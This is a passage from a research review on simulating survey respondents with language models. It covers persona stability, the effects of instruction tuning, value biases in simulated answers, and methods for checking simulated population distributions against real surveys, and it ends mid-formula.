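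Of the three models, the proprietary GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most strongly correlated answers, and they were at least as reliable as people's answers with every type of persona. The amount of noise in simulated answers therefore depends on the model and on how researchers obtain the answers. GPT-6.1 Sol answered the whole questionnaire at once, while the open models answered one question at a time.

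Park and colleagues found even greater consistency in their simulations of interviewed people. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 twice with the same prompts for 200 of their participants and compared the two runs with the participants' own answers in the two waves.

| Same answer both times | Simulation from interview | Simulation from interview and surveys | The people themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 96% | 95% | 80% |
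| Big Five personality items | 92% | 91% | 58% |
| Economic games | 89% | 87% | 53% |

On the General Social Survey, the simulation based on the interview and surveys gave the same answer in both runs 95 percent of the time but matched the real person only 73 percent of the time. Most of its mistakes must therefore be the same in both runs, so averaging over more runs would not remove them. Noise in people's answers explains part of the mismatch. For questions with ordered options, correcting for inconsistency in both the simulated and real answers raises the correlation between them from 0.64 to 0.74, and almost all of the correction is for inconsistency in the real answers. The rest of the gap comes from the model's persistent errors.

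A simulated person may repeat every answer just because the model always draws the same inference from the same text, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6's identical answers for two Lithuanian women who disagreed.

In Park and colleagues' study, people gave their interviews and first survey answers in the same phase, so a passing mood could have affected both and made the interviews look more informative than they were. But the ranking of the five types of simulation did not change when the researchers scored the simulations against the second-wave answers, given two weeks later. The advantage of interviews over demographics therefore does not seem to depend on how people felt at the time.

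### A steady questionnaire and a fading character

A model can also keep giving the same questionnaire answers while the character becomes less recognizable in conversation. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stable Personas*, using descriptions of people with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Seven models played these people in 18-turn conversations with a neutral partner. After turns 6, 12 and 18, each model answered in character a 12-item ADHD questionnaire with a maximum score of 36. Three of the seven models also rated the conversations on the observer version of the same scale, without seeing the persona descriptions.

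Between turns 6 and 18, the average self-reported score rose by 0.20 points for the high-ADHD personas and did not change for the moderate ones. The observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-ADHD personas and 2.4 for the moderate ones. For the high-ADHD personas, the drop ranged from 1.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 with GPT 5.1. These models date from late 2025, so current ones may stay in character better or worse.

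Five psychologists rated 20 of the written narratives from a related experiment, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of the models, which makes the use of language models as raters less of a concern. But the models agreed less with one another as the conversations went on. A neutral conversation may also drift toward subjects that give a person few opportunities to show symptoms, so lower ratings would not necessarily mean that the character had faded.

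The steady self-reports are easier to explain, because the prompt described the symptoms the questionnaire covered and the model had the same description to work from each time. In the part of the study that compared separate conversations, the assigned persona accounted for 92.3 percent of the variance in self-reports, but the personas were chosen to be very different, with average scores ranging from 1.2 for low ADHD to 29.0 for high ADHD. Differences this large produce a high reliability value even when each persona's scores vary a fair amount.

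Without any persona, the models reported an average ADHD symptom score of 14.7, while observers gave their narratives only 2.2. A model's description of itself can therefore differ greatly from the way it writes. The same could happen with values. If a narrator's story says that tradition is important, the model might keep choosing "very much like me" on the survey after the narrator has stopped expressing traditional attitudes in conversation.

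### Change over years

Over longer periods, a simulated person's answers should not stay perfectly stable. Real people lose jobs, have children, become ill and react to public events, and some of their answers change as a result. A fixed story gains no new events between waves, so if a researcher sends the same prompt to the same model three years later, the second wave is only another draw from the same probabilities.

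Yu and colleagues simulated three Pew surveys, one from spring 2018 and the others from July and November 2021. Between the first and second, real Americans lived through a presidential election and the start of a pandemic, but the Anamnesis stories did not change. Each narrator answered a survey only once, so the study could not measure how a narrator's answers change over time. The Berkeley group's later work on economic games added a question that establishes the current year, but this does not give the model any information about what has happened to the narrator in the meantime.

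The model may change between waves even if the simulated person's life history stays the same. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that the behavior of commercial models can change between versions without announcement. A researcher who repeated a simulation after a year might mistake the effects of a software update for a shift in public opinion. Keeping a copy of an open-weight model avoids this, but its training data will become increasingly out of date.

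In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested whether base models could predict real people's later survey answers from their earlier ones. They used Americans' Changing Lives, a US panel with waves in 1986, 1989, 1994, 2001, 2011 and 2019. They gave the models a person's answers from the first five waves, including earlier answers to the target question, and had them predict the 2019 answer. The best of 35 models, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65 percent of the time. To judge that figure, one would want to know how often people gave the same answer in 2019 as in 2011.

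The researchers also estimated how much accuracy would improve with larger models. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the answers people actually gave, and found that accuracy rose linearly as loss fell. Raising accuracy by five percentage points would require loss to fall by 0.36, which they estimate would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power in training. They project a maximum accuracy of 77 percent.

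That ceiling is doubtful. Yi's loss was 0.9, so extending the line to a loss of zero adds about 12 points to its 65 percent, which is apparently where the projection comes from. But a model with zero loss would give full probability to every correct answer and so always be right, which means the line must bend somewhere. The estimates also cover only the effect of larger-scale initial training on base models with up to 70 billion parameters. Current models are far more capable and have had much more of other kinds of training, which the researchers explicitly do not rule out as a source of improvement. The result does suggest that forecasting individual lives improves more slowly with scale than most of the other tasks in the study.

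More recent models have also had difficulty predicting later answers. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel whose members answer questionnaires year after year. They built digital twins from 34 background facts and members' answers from before 2023, then predicted the same members' answers to other questionnaires from 2023 onward. The next table gives the share of exact matches for the panel's regular questions on subjects such as health, religion, politics and values.

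| Information in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | n/a |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Background facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| The same, with the most relevant earlier answers added | 53.1% | 53.4% |

The last row uses answers selected by similarity of meaning. Adding years of earlier answers to the background facts raised accuracy by about two percentage points. The twins did best on questions that most people answer the same way, where a correct prediction shows little about the individual. Because the earlier answers were to different questions, the study cannot separate errors caused by people changing their minds from those caused by missing information.

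### Adding new events to a life

Researchers can try to make a simulated person change by updating the prompt. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation of German opinion on ending approvals of new combustion-engine cars from 2035. At the end of each simulated quarter, the model receives the person's profile and previous answers, the current distribution of support nationwide and in the person's federal state, and sometimes a recent event. It then outputs whether the person has "stayed" or "switched".

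The prompt also calls the original survey answer an important anchor and tells the model to change position only for a clear reason. This wording may well produce a realistic amount of change, but it also helps determine how often the simulated people switch answers. Stable answers would therefore not be enough to show that the model had given them lasting views.

*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses three small instruction-tuned models to simulate 100 members of Understanding Society, a long-running study of UK households. The researchers updated the simulated people with real events and compared them with the panel, using 15 waves of the study. Their method, LifeMem, turns members' survey answers about their lives into short statements of what happened to them, and leaves out the questions used for testing.

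LifeMem stores the events in two ways. For each new question, it finds the five most relevant events, reducing an event's weight by about 10 percent per wave. An event from 14 waves ago therefore counts a little under a quarter as much as an equally relevant new one. LifeMem also trains a small set of additional model parameters for each person and updates them after every wave, using the new events and a few old ones. Two people who start with similar profiles can therefore become more different as their lives diverge.

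The researchers tracked how answers changed from one wave to the next, for example from "satisfied" to "dissatisfied", and compared the distribution of these changes in the simulated and human samples. Lower figures in the table mean a closer match.

| What the model knew about the person | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed profile | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.347 |
| Profile and random events | 0.380 | 0.392 | 0.347 |
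| Profile and full history of events | 0.363 | 0.353 | 0.320 |
| LifeMem | 0.333 | 0.340 | 0.306 |

Updating the profile helped with all three models, and the person's own events worked better than random ones. But the improvement over a fixed profile was only 6 to 14 percent, and for Ministral it could be due to chance. The researchers switched off random sampling, so a simulated person with a fixed profile should have given the same answer to a repeated question in every wave. Fifteen waves of real events therefore matched the human pattern of change only slightly better than answers that never changed.

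This measure also does not account for who changes. If one person in ten becomes dissatisfied between two waves, a simulation in which a different tenth of the sample becomes dissatisfied gets a perfect score. The measure therefore tests the population claim for changes in answers rather than the answers themselves, and does not test the person claim.

Models also tend to react too strongly to new information. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people read a news-style text on a subject such as crime or health care before giving their views on spending. The text moved real people's answers on the same subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. It moved the answers of demographic personas by 0.64 on Qwen and 0.45 on Gemma, and adding lasting deviations reduced these effects to 0.39 and 0.31. Park and colleagues found the same tendency in five other experiments, where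 the typical effect was 8.2 times the human one with demographic personas and 4.9 times with interviews and survey answers. If a researcher adds a job loss to a narrator's story, the narrator's opinions may change much more than a real person's would.

No published study appears to have updated an invented life story between waves and compared the answers with those of a real panel. LifeMem uses events from real people's lives. For a fictional narrator, the researcher would have to invent the events too, and there would be no real person whose later answers could be compared with the narrator's. Researchers could still test the average effect of an event such as losing a job. Understanding Society includes people who lost their jobs between two waves, and researchers could compare the average change in their answers with the average change when a job loss is added to invented stories. A close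 match would show that the model responds to a job loss as people do on average.

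## Whose values fill in what the story leaves out?

The narrator who remembers the red roses says nothing about genetically modified food, but the model still has to answer the Pew questions about it. Its answer may follow from the story, since someone who went to school hungry might care more about cheap food than about how farmers grow it. It may also reflect the narrator's social group or the model's own leanings. Researchers can partly separate these sources by changing either the text or the model while keeping the other the same.

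### When a model writes the life

If a model invents the life, its leanings can enter the text before anyone asks a question. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this with about a million descriptions of Americans. They drew 1,000 people per state from census data and described them in four ways, with progressively more model-written content:

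- The plainest description contains only census facts such as age, sex, race and state.
- The second adds facts such as income, education and occupation, which a model chooses from fixed lists.
- The third adds details that the model words freely, such as political affiliation and leisure preferences.
- The fullest is a free-form portrait that the model writes from the census facts.

A model then read each description and voted in the US presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the descriptions and cast the votes, the census facts alone gave the most realistic result for 2024. The simulated electorate moved left as model-written detail increased, and the Democrats won every state with the free-form portraits. The same shift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the training text presumably included the real results.

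The same model voted in every condition, so its own leanings as a voter can explain the shift only if the added text brought them out. Li and colleagues also had each of six models answer from descriptions the others wrote, and the bias was not specific to one model. But the direction can differ, since a seventh model, Yi-34B Chat, leaned strongly to the right.

Part of the explanation may be that the model makes too many of its invented people Democrats, which would tilt the simulated votes toward Democrats. But the answers also shifted on subjects with no direct link to party. With more model-written detail, the simulated people more often chose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, valued the humanities over science and engineering, and preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*. These questions had no human answers for comparison, so the shift is not necessarily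 an error. For 500 Pew questions that did have human answers, the researchers again report that model-written content increased the bias.

The portraits were also unusually cheerful. An automated analysis found that their tone became more positive as the models added detail. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, and hardship was largely absent, although the prompt asked for realistic and unbiased descriptions. By contrast, a base model invented the red-roses narrator, who might by some standards be considered homeless.

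All the models in this study were instruction-tuned, so it does not show that base models write equally slanted lives. The Anthology study offers a rough comparison. A base model wrote its ordinary stories, and an instruction-tuned Mixtral wrote a variant set after receiving each respondent's demographics. When the base version of Llama-3-70B answered the political survey, the variant stories gave a distance of 0.419 from the human answers, the worst of any method, compared with 0.313 for the ordinary stories. When the base version of Mixtral answered, the variant stories did slightly better than the ordinary ones. An instruction-tuned author therefore does not always make the answers less accurate, though the two sets of stories also differed in how much the author knew about the respondent.

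Extra detail does not always introduce bias. In Park and colleagues' study, adding real people's interviews and survey answers to the prompt reduced the average error in the sample's mean answers from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. The two studies used different models and questions, but the contrast suggests that the source of the detail matters.

A base model has its own leanings, which come from its training text. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that this text may represent some groups poorly and may misrepresent how people behave and how they describe their behavior. Matching stories to a survey's demographics addresses only the first problem. It can supply enough 70-year-olds, but those who write about their lives online may hold different views from those who don't.

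### The case for base models

Kang argues that much of the reported failure to simulate people comes from telling an assistant to play a person. In Kang's view, the assistant produces its interpretation of how a person ought to behave, whereas a base model continues the text as its human authors might have. If so, the studies that found stereotyped or uniform answers mostly tested the wrong kind of model.

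Kang's main evidence comes from conversations. One test measured how well models predicted what people had written on Reddit. Predicting each token was about as hard as choosing among 13 equally likely options for the base version of Qwen3-14B, and among 86 for the instruction-tuned version. The tuned model predicted text it had generated itself much more easily, so its predictions had moved away from what people write.

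Another test used conversations in which a person with a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating, plans a trip with an assistant. When the assistant asked "Hi, how are you doing today?", the real person and the base model both said they were fine and thanked it. The instruction-tuned model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Across model families, tuned models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people.

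These results make it plausible that tuning also distorts survey answers, but they involve neither surveys nor life stories. The base models continued the conversation, while the tuned models were instructed to simulate the user. This fairly compares two ways of simulating people, but it does not isolate the effect of training, because the prompts also differed.

### The same stories before and after tuning

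The most direct test is in an appendix to the Anthology study. Moon and colleagues ran the Pew food survey on the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models, using the same backstories. The table shows how far the models' answers were from the human answers. It uses the better demographic persona for each model and greedy matching for the backstories.

| Model | Demographic persona | Backstory | Reduction with backstory |
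|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 0.238 | 0.227 | 5% |
| Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | 0.422 | 0.413 | 2% |
| Mixtral-8x22B, base | 0.260 | 0.247 | 5% |
| Mixtral-8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.532 | 0.472 | 11% |

This supports the Berkeley group's preference for base models. With the backstories, the tuned versions were 1.8 and 1.9 times as far from the human answers as the base versions. The correlations between questions were also less accurate after tuning.

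The backstories themselves helped much less than the choice of model. Switching from a tuned model to its base version reduced the distance about 17 times as much as switching from a demographic persona to a backstory on the base model. Backstories kept their small advantage after tuning, and in Mixtral that advantage was larger in the tuned model than in the base one. Tuning made the models less accurate with every kind of prompt, so it does not seem to interfere specifically with their use of a life story.

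Base training alone did not ensure a closer match to the human answers. With backstories, the smaller Llama-3-8B, also a base model, was about as far from those answers as the tuned 70B model. The test covered only one survey and compared only group distributions.

Newer comparisons vary the training stage but use demographic labels instead of life stories. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The models wrote free-text answers, either as members of the general public or as members of one of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. Another model assigned each answer to one of the survey's four options. In the table, a group difference of 1 would mean that the simulated groups differed from one another as much as the real ones.

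| Model pair | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Group differences, base | Group differences, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.70 | 2.06 |

Spreading the answers evenly over the four options would have given a distance of 0.582, so two of the three tuned models did worse than a method that ignores the question. They also roughly doubled the differences between groups, while the base models understated them by about 30 percent. So when a short description leaves an answer open, a tuned model seems to fill it in with an exaggerated picture of the group, while a base model relies on the group too little.

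Tuned models were generally more accurate than base models when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for the percentage of people who would choose each option, so they had kept their knowledge of public opinion. The researchers offer two explanations for why tuned models failed to answer as individuals. Tuning may create an assistant character that then has to imitate someone else, or it may make outputs less varied. The study cannot show which explanation is right, or whether the largest current models behave the same way, because their developers do not release the base versions.

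The size of the effect also depends on the model. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three open-weight models Taiwanese voters' answers to some questions in an election survey and had them predict the answers to others. The effects of safety training varied greatly between model families. The models also predicted some views much better than others, with accuracy ranging from 67 percent for attitudes to political parties to 23 percent for views on Taiwan's sovereignty.

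### How a slight leaning becomes unanimous

Tuning also changes what happens when a description fits several answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o 50 times on each combination of Pew question and demographic persona. For 57 percent of the combinations, it gave the same answer every time. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of attempts.

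To find the cause, Jang and colleagues had models draw answers from stated distributions, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B. They measured the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For OLMo-2, whose developers have released every stage of its training, the average distance rose at each step:

| Stage of training | Distance from the target |
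|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After learning from example answers | 0.321 |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

In a further test, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and added only part of the change that the first tuning step had made to the model's weights. The distance increased as they added more of the change. By contrast, additional training on code did not make another model worse at the task. These results are good evidence that instruction tuning itself causes much of the problem. The base models were also unreliable, and each failed on at least two of the five distributions in the comparison.

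A person with a settled view would repeat an answer, so a model that does the same is not necessarily wrong. But repetition can distort the totals when many stories leave the same question open. Suppose 1,000 narrators each have a story that makes "yes" 60 percent likely and "no" 40 percent likely. A model that samples correctly will produce about 600 yeses and 400 noes, while one that always gives the likelier answer will produce 1,000 yeses. A small leaning in the invented lives could grow in the same way. This may help explain how Li and colleagues' simulated Democrats won every state, though the study did not test it.

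### More trusting, better informed and keener on technology

A real person's record does not remove the model's leanings either. In the Columbia mega-study, digital twins given a full personal record still answered more like the generic model than like the person. Across the 164 outcomes, the twins' mean answer differed from that of the people they represented by an average of 0.352 standard deviations.

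Peng and colleagues found that many of the differences formed a pattern. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and can be trusted. They were more willing to pay taxes to improve everyone's health care and more supportive of government regulation of fees and surcharges. They were more accepting of algorithms in hiring and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. They also rated ideas as less creative when they believed the ideas came from humans.

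The twins also made too few mistakes. On questions with correct answers, such as those about market fees, they tended to show perfect knowledge. They did not become more likely to choose a product when a clearly worse version of it was added to the options, as people often do, nor did they share people's tendency to favor a middle option over the extremes. The model answered as someone better informed than the real person, even though the prompt included that person's answers to tests of reasoning and knowledge, which gave evidence of what they got wrong.

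These comparisons were exploratory, and Peng and colleagues could not determine where the biases came from. They mention the training text, the human feedback used in tuning, and the standing instructions that developers give a model as possible sources. Running the same records through a base model and its tuned version would separate the effects of tuning from those of the training text.

Park and colleagues found almost no political bias in simulated answers to 92 General Social Survey items on which liberals and conservatives tend to differ. On average, the answers were 0.03 standard deviations too liberal when the model had only demographics, and 0.01 too conservative when it had interviews and survey answers. Errors on individual questions were much larger, so those in opposite directions must have largely canceled out.

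This result does not contradict the mega-study, because simulated answers can overstate trust or enthusiasm for technology without favoring one party. The studies also used different models and questions. The result does not contradict Li and colleagues' landslide either, because even the shortest Stanford prompts stated the participant's real ideology and party, whereas Li and colleagues let a model invent them. If an invented life story never mentions politics, the model has to infer the narrator's ideology and party, so the near-zero lean may not hold for fictional narrators.

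### Stated values and choices about money

To see whether simulations could predict people's behavior as well as their stated values, Park and colleagues had their participants play five economic games for real money: the Dictator Game, both roles in the Trust Game, a public goods game, and the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, players decide how much to put into a shared fund. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

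| Source of the predicted choices | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The sample's average choice for everyone | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 0.27 |
| Model fine-tuned on interviews, surveys and other people's choices | 0.24 |
| The same people two weeks later | 0.21 |

Richer accounts did not help, partly because people were themselves inconsistent. Their second set of choices was only 0.07 closer to their first than the average choice was, which left little room for personal detail to improve the predictions.

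The simulated players also favored choices that maximize earnings, such as keeping all the money in the Dictator Game, more than real players did. On the researchers' measure of this tendency, simulations given demographics scored 0.042, those given interviews and survey answers scored 0.043, and real players scored 0.013. Fine-tuning produced the opposite bias, with nearly all simulated players choosing the same way and contributing too much.

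Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. The games alone cannot confirm this, because a participant who spoke of generosity and then kept the money may have acted against a stated value or may not have thought it applied to a stranger in an online game. The researchers propose asking people to make hypothetical choices about dividing money, which might predict real choices better than interviews do. A fictional narrator, however generous in the story, makes no real choices to compare with the model's.

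A base model would not necessarily solve the problem. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining and repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The base model, however, did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Its advantage remained when both versions received identical prompts, so it came from the difference in training.

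In single-round games, the tuned models gave the better prediction about four times as often as the base models. They also predicted better on choices between lotteries and in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts predictions toward how people should act according to theory. That helps when real behavior is close to the theory, but not when players have begun to reward or punish each other for earlier moves. These results support Kang's claim that an assistant models how people ought to behave, but they also show that doing so sometimes gives the better prediction. The Stanford games resemble the single-round games more than the long ones, so a base model might have predicted them no better than Claude did.

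## Is it enough if only the spread of values in a population is wanted?

Many people who simulate surveys have no interest in any particular respondent. A campaign may want to know what share of voters would oppose a policy, and a sociologist may want to know whether older people value tradition more than younger ones. If the simulated answers have the right distribution, these users don't need any simulated respondent to match a real person. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total. These users need only the population claim to be true, and researchers can test that claim for fictional narrators as well as for digital twins.

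D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) defend this position in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*. They argue that no single score can show whether a simulated sample is good, because each use depends on a different property of the data. Filling in missing answers requires accuracy for individuals, while studying how divided a public is requires a realistic spread.

### Totals for single questions

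D'Ecclesiis and colleagues tested this with a 2024 survey of working-age people in all 27 EU countries. They gave four models a detailed profile of each respondent and had them answer questions about artificial intelligence. For comparison, they trained a random forest on other respondents' answers. The first three columns of figures below cover general attitudes to AI, averaged over five questions on a scale from 1 to 4. The last column covers specific workplace uses of AI, such as monitoring staff.

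| Source of the answers | Correlation with the person | Spread (people = 1) | Wasserstein distance, general attitudes | Wasserstein distance, workplace uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.229 | 0.247 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.221 | 0.408 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.171 | 0.383 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.119 | 0.301 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 | 1.33 | 0.250 | 0.696 |

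On general attitudes, GPT-4.1 mini predicted individuals worse than the random forest did, but its distribution was much closer to the real one, and its average was only 0.02 points too low. This supports the users' case, although the random forest is a weak baseline for comparing distributions. It predicts the average answer for each profile, so its predictions necessarily vary less than people's answers do. A statistician could widen the spread of its predictions by adding random error of a realistic size.

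The models did not repeat this success on questions about workplace uses. All four portrayed people as more hostile to these uses than they were, by 0.26 to 0.69 points, and all four produced distributions further from the real one than the random forest's. A researcher who checked only the general questions would have missed this.

Results from other countries are also mixed. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 answer 27 questions from the World Values Survey as each of 2,012 Singaporeans, 30 times per person. The simulated averages missed the real ones by about 0.4 standard deviations. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), real Singaporeans rated divorce 4.1 on average, and the simulated ones rated it about 6. For seven of the 27 questions, all of the more than 60,000 answers in at least one of the two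 simulated samples were identical. Real Singaporeans did not all agree even about theft, which they rated 1.33 on average, compared with a simulated average of 1.00.

Newer models can do much better when they start from a survey result. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a question and had them state the percentages for a group within the country, such as an age band. On questions new to the test, about 3.7 and 3.3 percent of answers, respectively, would have had to change to match the published group result. Imam's company sells a competing model, which was less accurate on these questions, so Imam had no commercial reason to overstate Claude's accuracy.

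Much of this accuracy comes from the national result. On a separate set of opinion questions, about 6 percent of the Claude models' answers would have had to change, compared with 6.8 percent for a simple formula that adds each group's usual deviation to the national figure. The models also stated percentages directly, without playing a persona. A user who wants only totals may therefore need neither personas nor life stories.

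When there is no recent survey to check against, a model's results on familiar questions can make it seem more accurate than it is. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues in which simulated totals came within about 4 percentage points of the survey result on a frequently polled question but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. Average errors for subgroups exceeded 10 points.

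### The wrong people and the wrong answers

Tigre and Souto separate two causes of a wrong total. The simulated sample may contain the wrong mix of people, or the model may give the wrong answers for the people it contains. Suppose 20 percent of a population is young, and 60 percent of the young and 40 percent of the rest support a policy. Total support is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44 percent. Suppose also that 40 percent of the simulated narrators are young, and that 70 percent of the young narrators and 45 percent of the rest support the policy. Total support in the simulation is then 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 45 = 55 percent.

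Weighting the narrators to the correct ages lowers the total to 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 45 = 50 percent, which removes 5 of the 11 points of error. The other 6 come from the narrators' answers and can be found only by comparing those answers with human ones. Matching fictional narrators to real respondents by demographics has the same limit.

### Country averages

The European Social Survey can be used to test whether models recover differences between whole populations. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated the answers of 685 respondents in each of 30 countries to 42 questions, mostly with the small instruction-tuned model Qwen 2.5-7B. For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the 30 simulated country averages and the real ones. Two random halves of the human sample had a median correlation of 0.98.

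With only gender, age and year of birth in the prompt, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and the country alone also gave 0.52. A full profile of 20 facts, including education, income and political orientation, gave 0.44, so the extra detail did not help.

Wang also gave respondents the wrong country. On questions whose scale ran in the expected direction, the correlation with the real country's averages was 0.40 when the profile named no country and 0.34 when the same profile named the wrong one. The model was evidently using the name, but this does not show whether it drew on knowledge of survey results or on national stereotypes.

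For 11 of the 42 questions, the model ranked the countries backwards. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. For 10 of the 11, a higher number meant less of what the question asked about, and the prompt gave only the range of numbers. The reversal largely disappeared when Wang labeled the ends of the scale in words, so the model had the right associations with the countries but had used the scale in reverse.

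Pooling all countries and questions gave a correlation of 0.82, which would have hidden this problem if reported alone. The correlation is that high because questions with longer scales have higher averages in both the real and the simulated data, so it mostly shows that the model kept its answers within the right range.

Averaging the real results of a country's neighbors, an alternative that needs no language model, gave a median correlation of 0.55, about the same as giving the model only the country's name. The typical error was 5.6 percent of the scale, compared with 18 percent for the model with full profiles, and the neighbors' average was closer on 41 of the 42 questions.

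The simulated countries also differed too little from one another, with averages that varied only 22 to 28 percent as much as the real ones, depending on the prompt. Suchecki and Florès, using the same round of the survey, also found that models give too little weight to country. A country's name can still put the countries in roughly the right order. Both of Wang's models are small and well behind current ones, so larger models may estimate the levels better.

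### Whole people instead of single questions

Some users of distributions need to know how opinions combine within people. A party strategist, for example, may ask how many voters are both religious and in favor of redistribution, which can't be worked out from the totals for each question. In the earlier example of four people and two questions, the simulated totals were exactly right, but two of the real people chose 4 or 5 both for the decline of religion and for tradition, and none of the simulated people did.

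The distance between profiles that Kumagae and Kaneko measure can reveal this kind of failure. When they calculate it from each real person to the nearest simulated one, they call the result the respondent coverage gap. The same four people show how it works:

1. Treat each person's answers as a point. Person A is (1, 1), B is (2, 2), C is (4, 4) and D is (5, 5). The simulated people are (2, 4), (5, 1), (1, 5) and (4, 2).
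2. Define the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers, as a share of the scale. The scale from 1 to 5 has a range of 4, so A and B are (1/4 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.25 apart.
3. Find the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one.
4. Find the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person.
5. Take the 95th percentile of each set of distances and divide the first by the second.

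| Real person | Distance to nearest simulated person | Distance to nearest other real person |
|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B (2, 2) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C (4, 4) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D (5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With only four people, the largest distance can stand in for the 95th percentile, so the gap is 0.50 / 0.25 = 2. The simulation covers the two moderate people as well as another real person would, but it leaves out the two with strong and consistent views. A high percentile makes the measure sensitive to people with unusual combinations of answers, whom an average would hide.

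Kumagae and Kaneko applied the measure to 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the American National Election Studies. They gave six models up to eight attributes of a group and had each model simulate 100 respondents, then compared them with 100 real members of the group. The prompt for each question also contained up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers.

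| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A separate human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of pairwise correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the human totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The third row contains artificial people, each made by combining answers at random. The answers to each question have the right distribution within the group, but each person's answers are unrelated to one another. All six language models covered real people less well than these artificial people did.

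The comparison favors the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same human respondents they then had to cover. These methods show what is achievable with human data, but someone without a survey could not use them. In a more informative test, the researchers gave the language models the same advantage by adjusting their answers to match the human totals for every question. The gap on the World Values Survey then fell to between 1.13 and 1.15, only slightly better than the 1.16 for independent answers, so the way the models combined opinions within a person added very little.

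The models failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B produced people who were close to typical respondents and did not cover the unusual ones. The over-determination that Suchecki and Florès describe could cause this, since people with the same description would be too similar. On the election survey, Qwen3.5-9B instead produced combinations of answers that were unusually far from those of any real respondent.

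Generating more simulated people reduced the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on part of the World Values Survey, while independent answers reached 1.00. Including all of a simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt reduced the gap for every model, and using stronger models such as GPT-5.4 usually reduced it too. Neither change brought the gap below that of the pairwise statistical model.

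None of these prompts contained a backstory. A life story might produce more varied and coherent people than a list of attributes, and the lasting differences between narrators in Anthology give some reason to expect this. Researchers could test this idea without new interviews by calculating the coverage gap for existing fictional narrators.

### Correcting simulated answers with a smaller survey

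If simulated totals are too unreliable to use alone, researchers can combine them with a human survey. The hope is that a survey of 600 people plus a simulation could be as precise as a survey of 1,000. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for doing this. It needs a model's predictions for a large number of people and, for a smaller sample, both predictions and real answers. In its weighted form, the estimate is:

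estimate = average human answer + λ × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction for the people interviewed)

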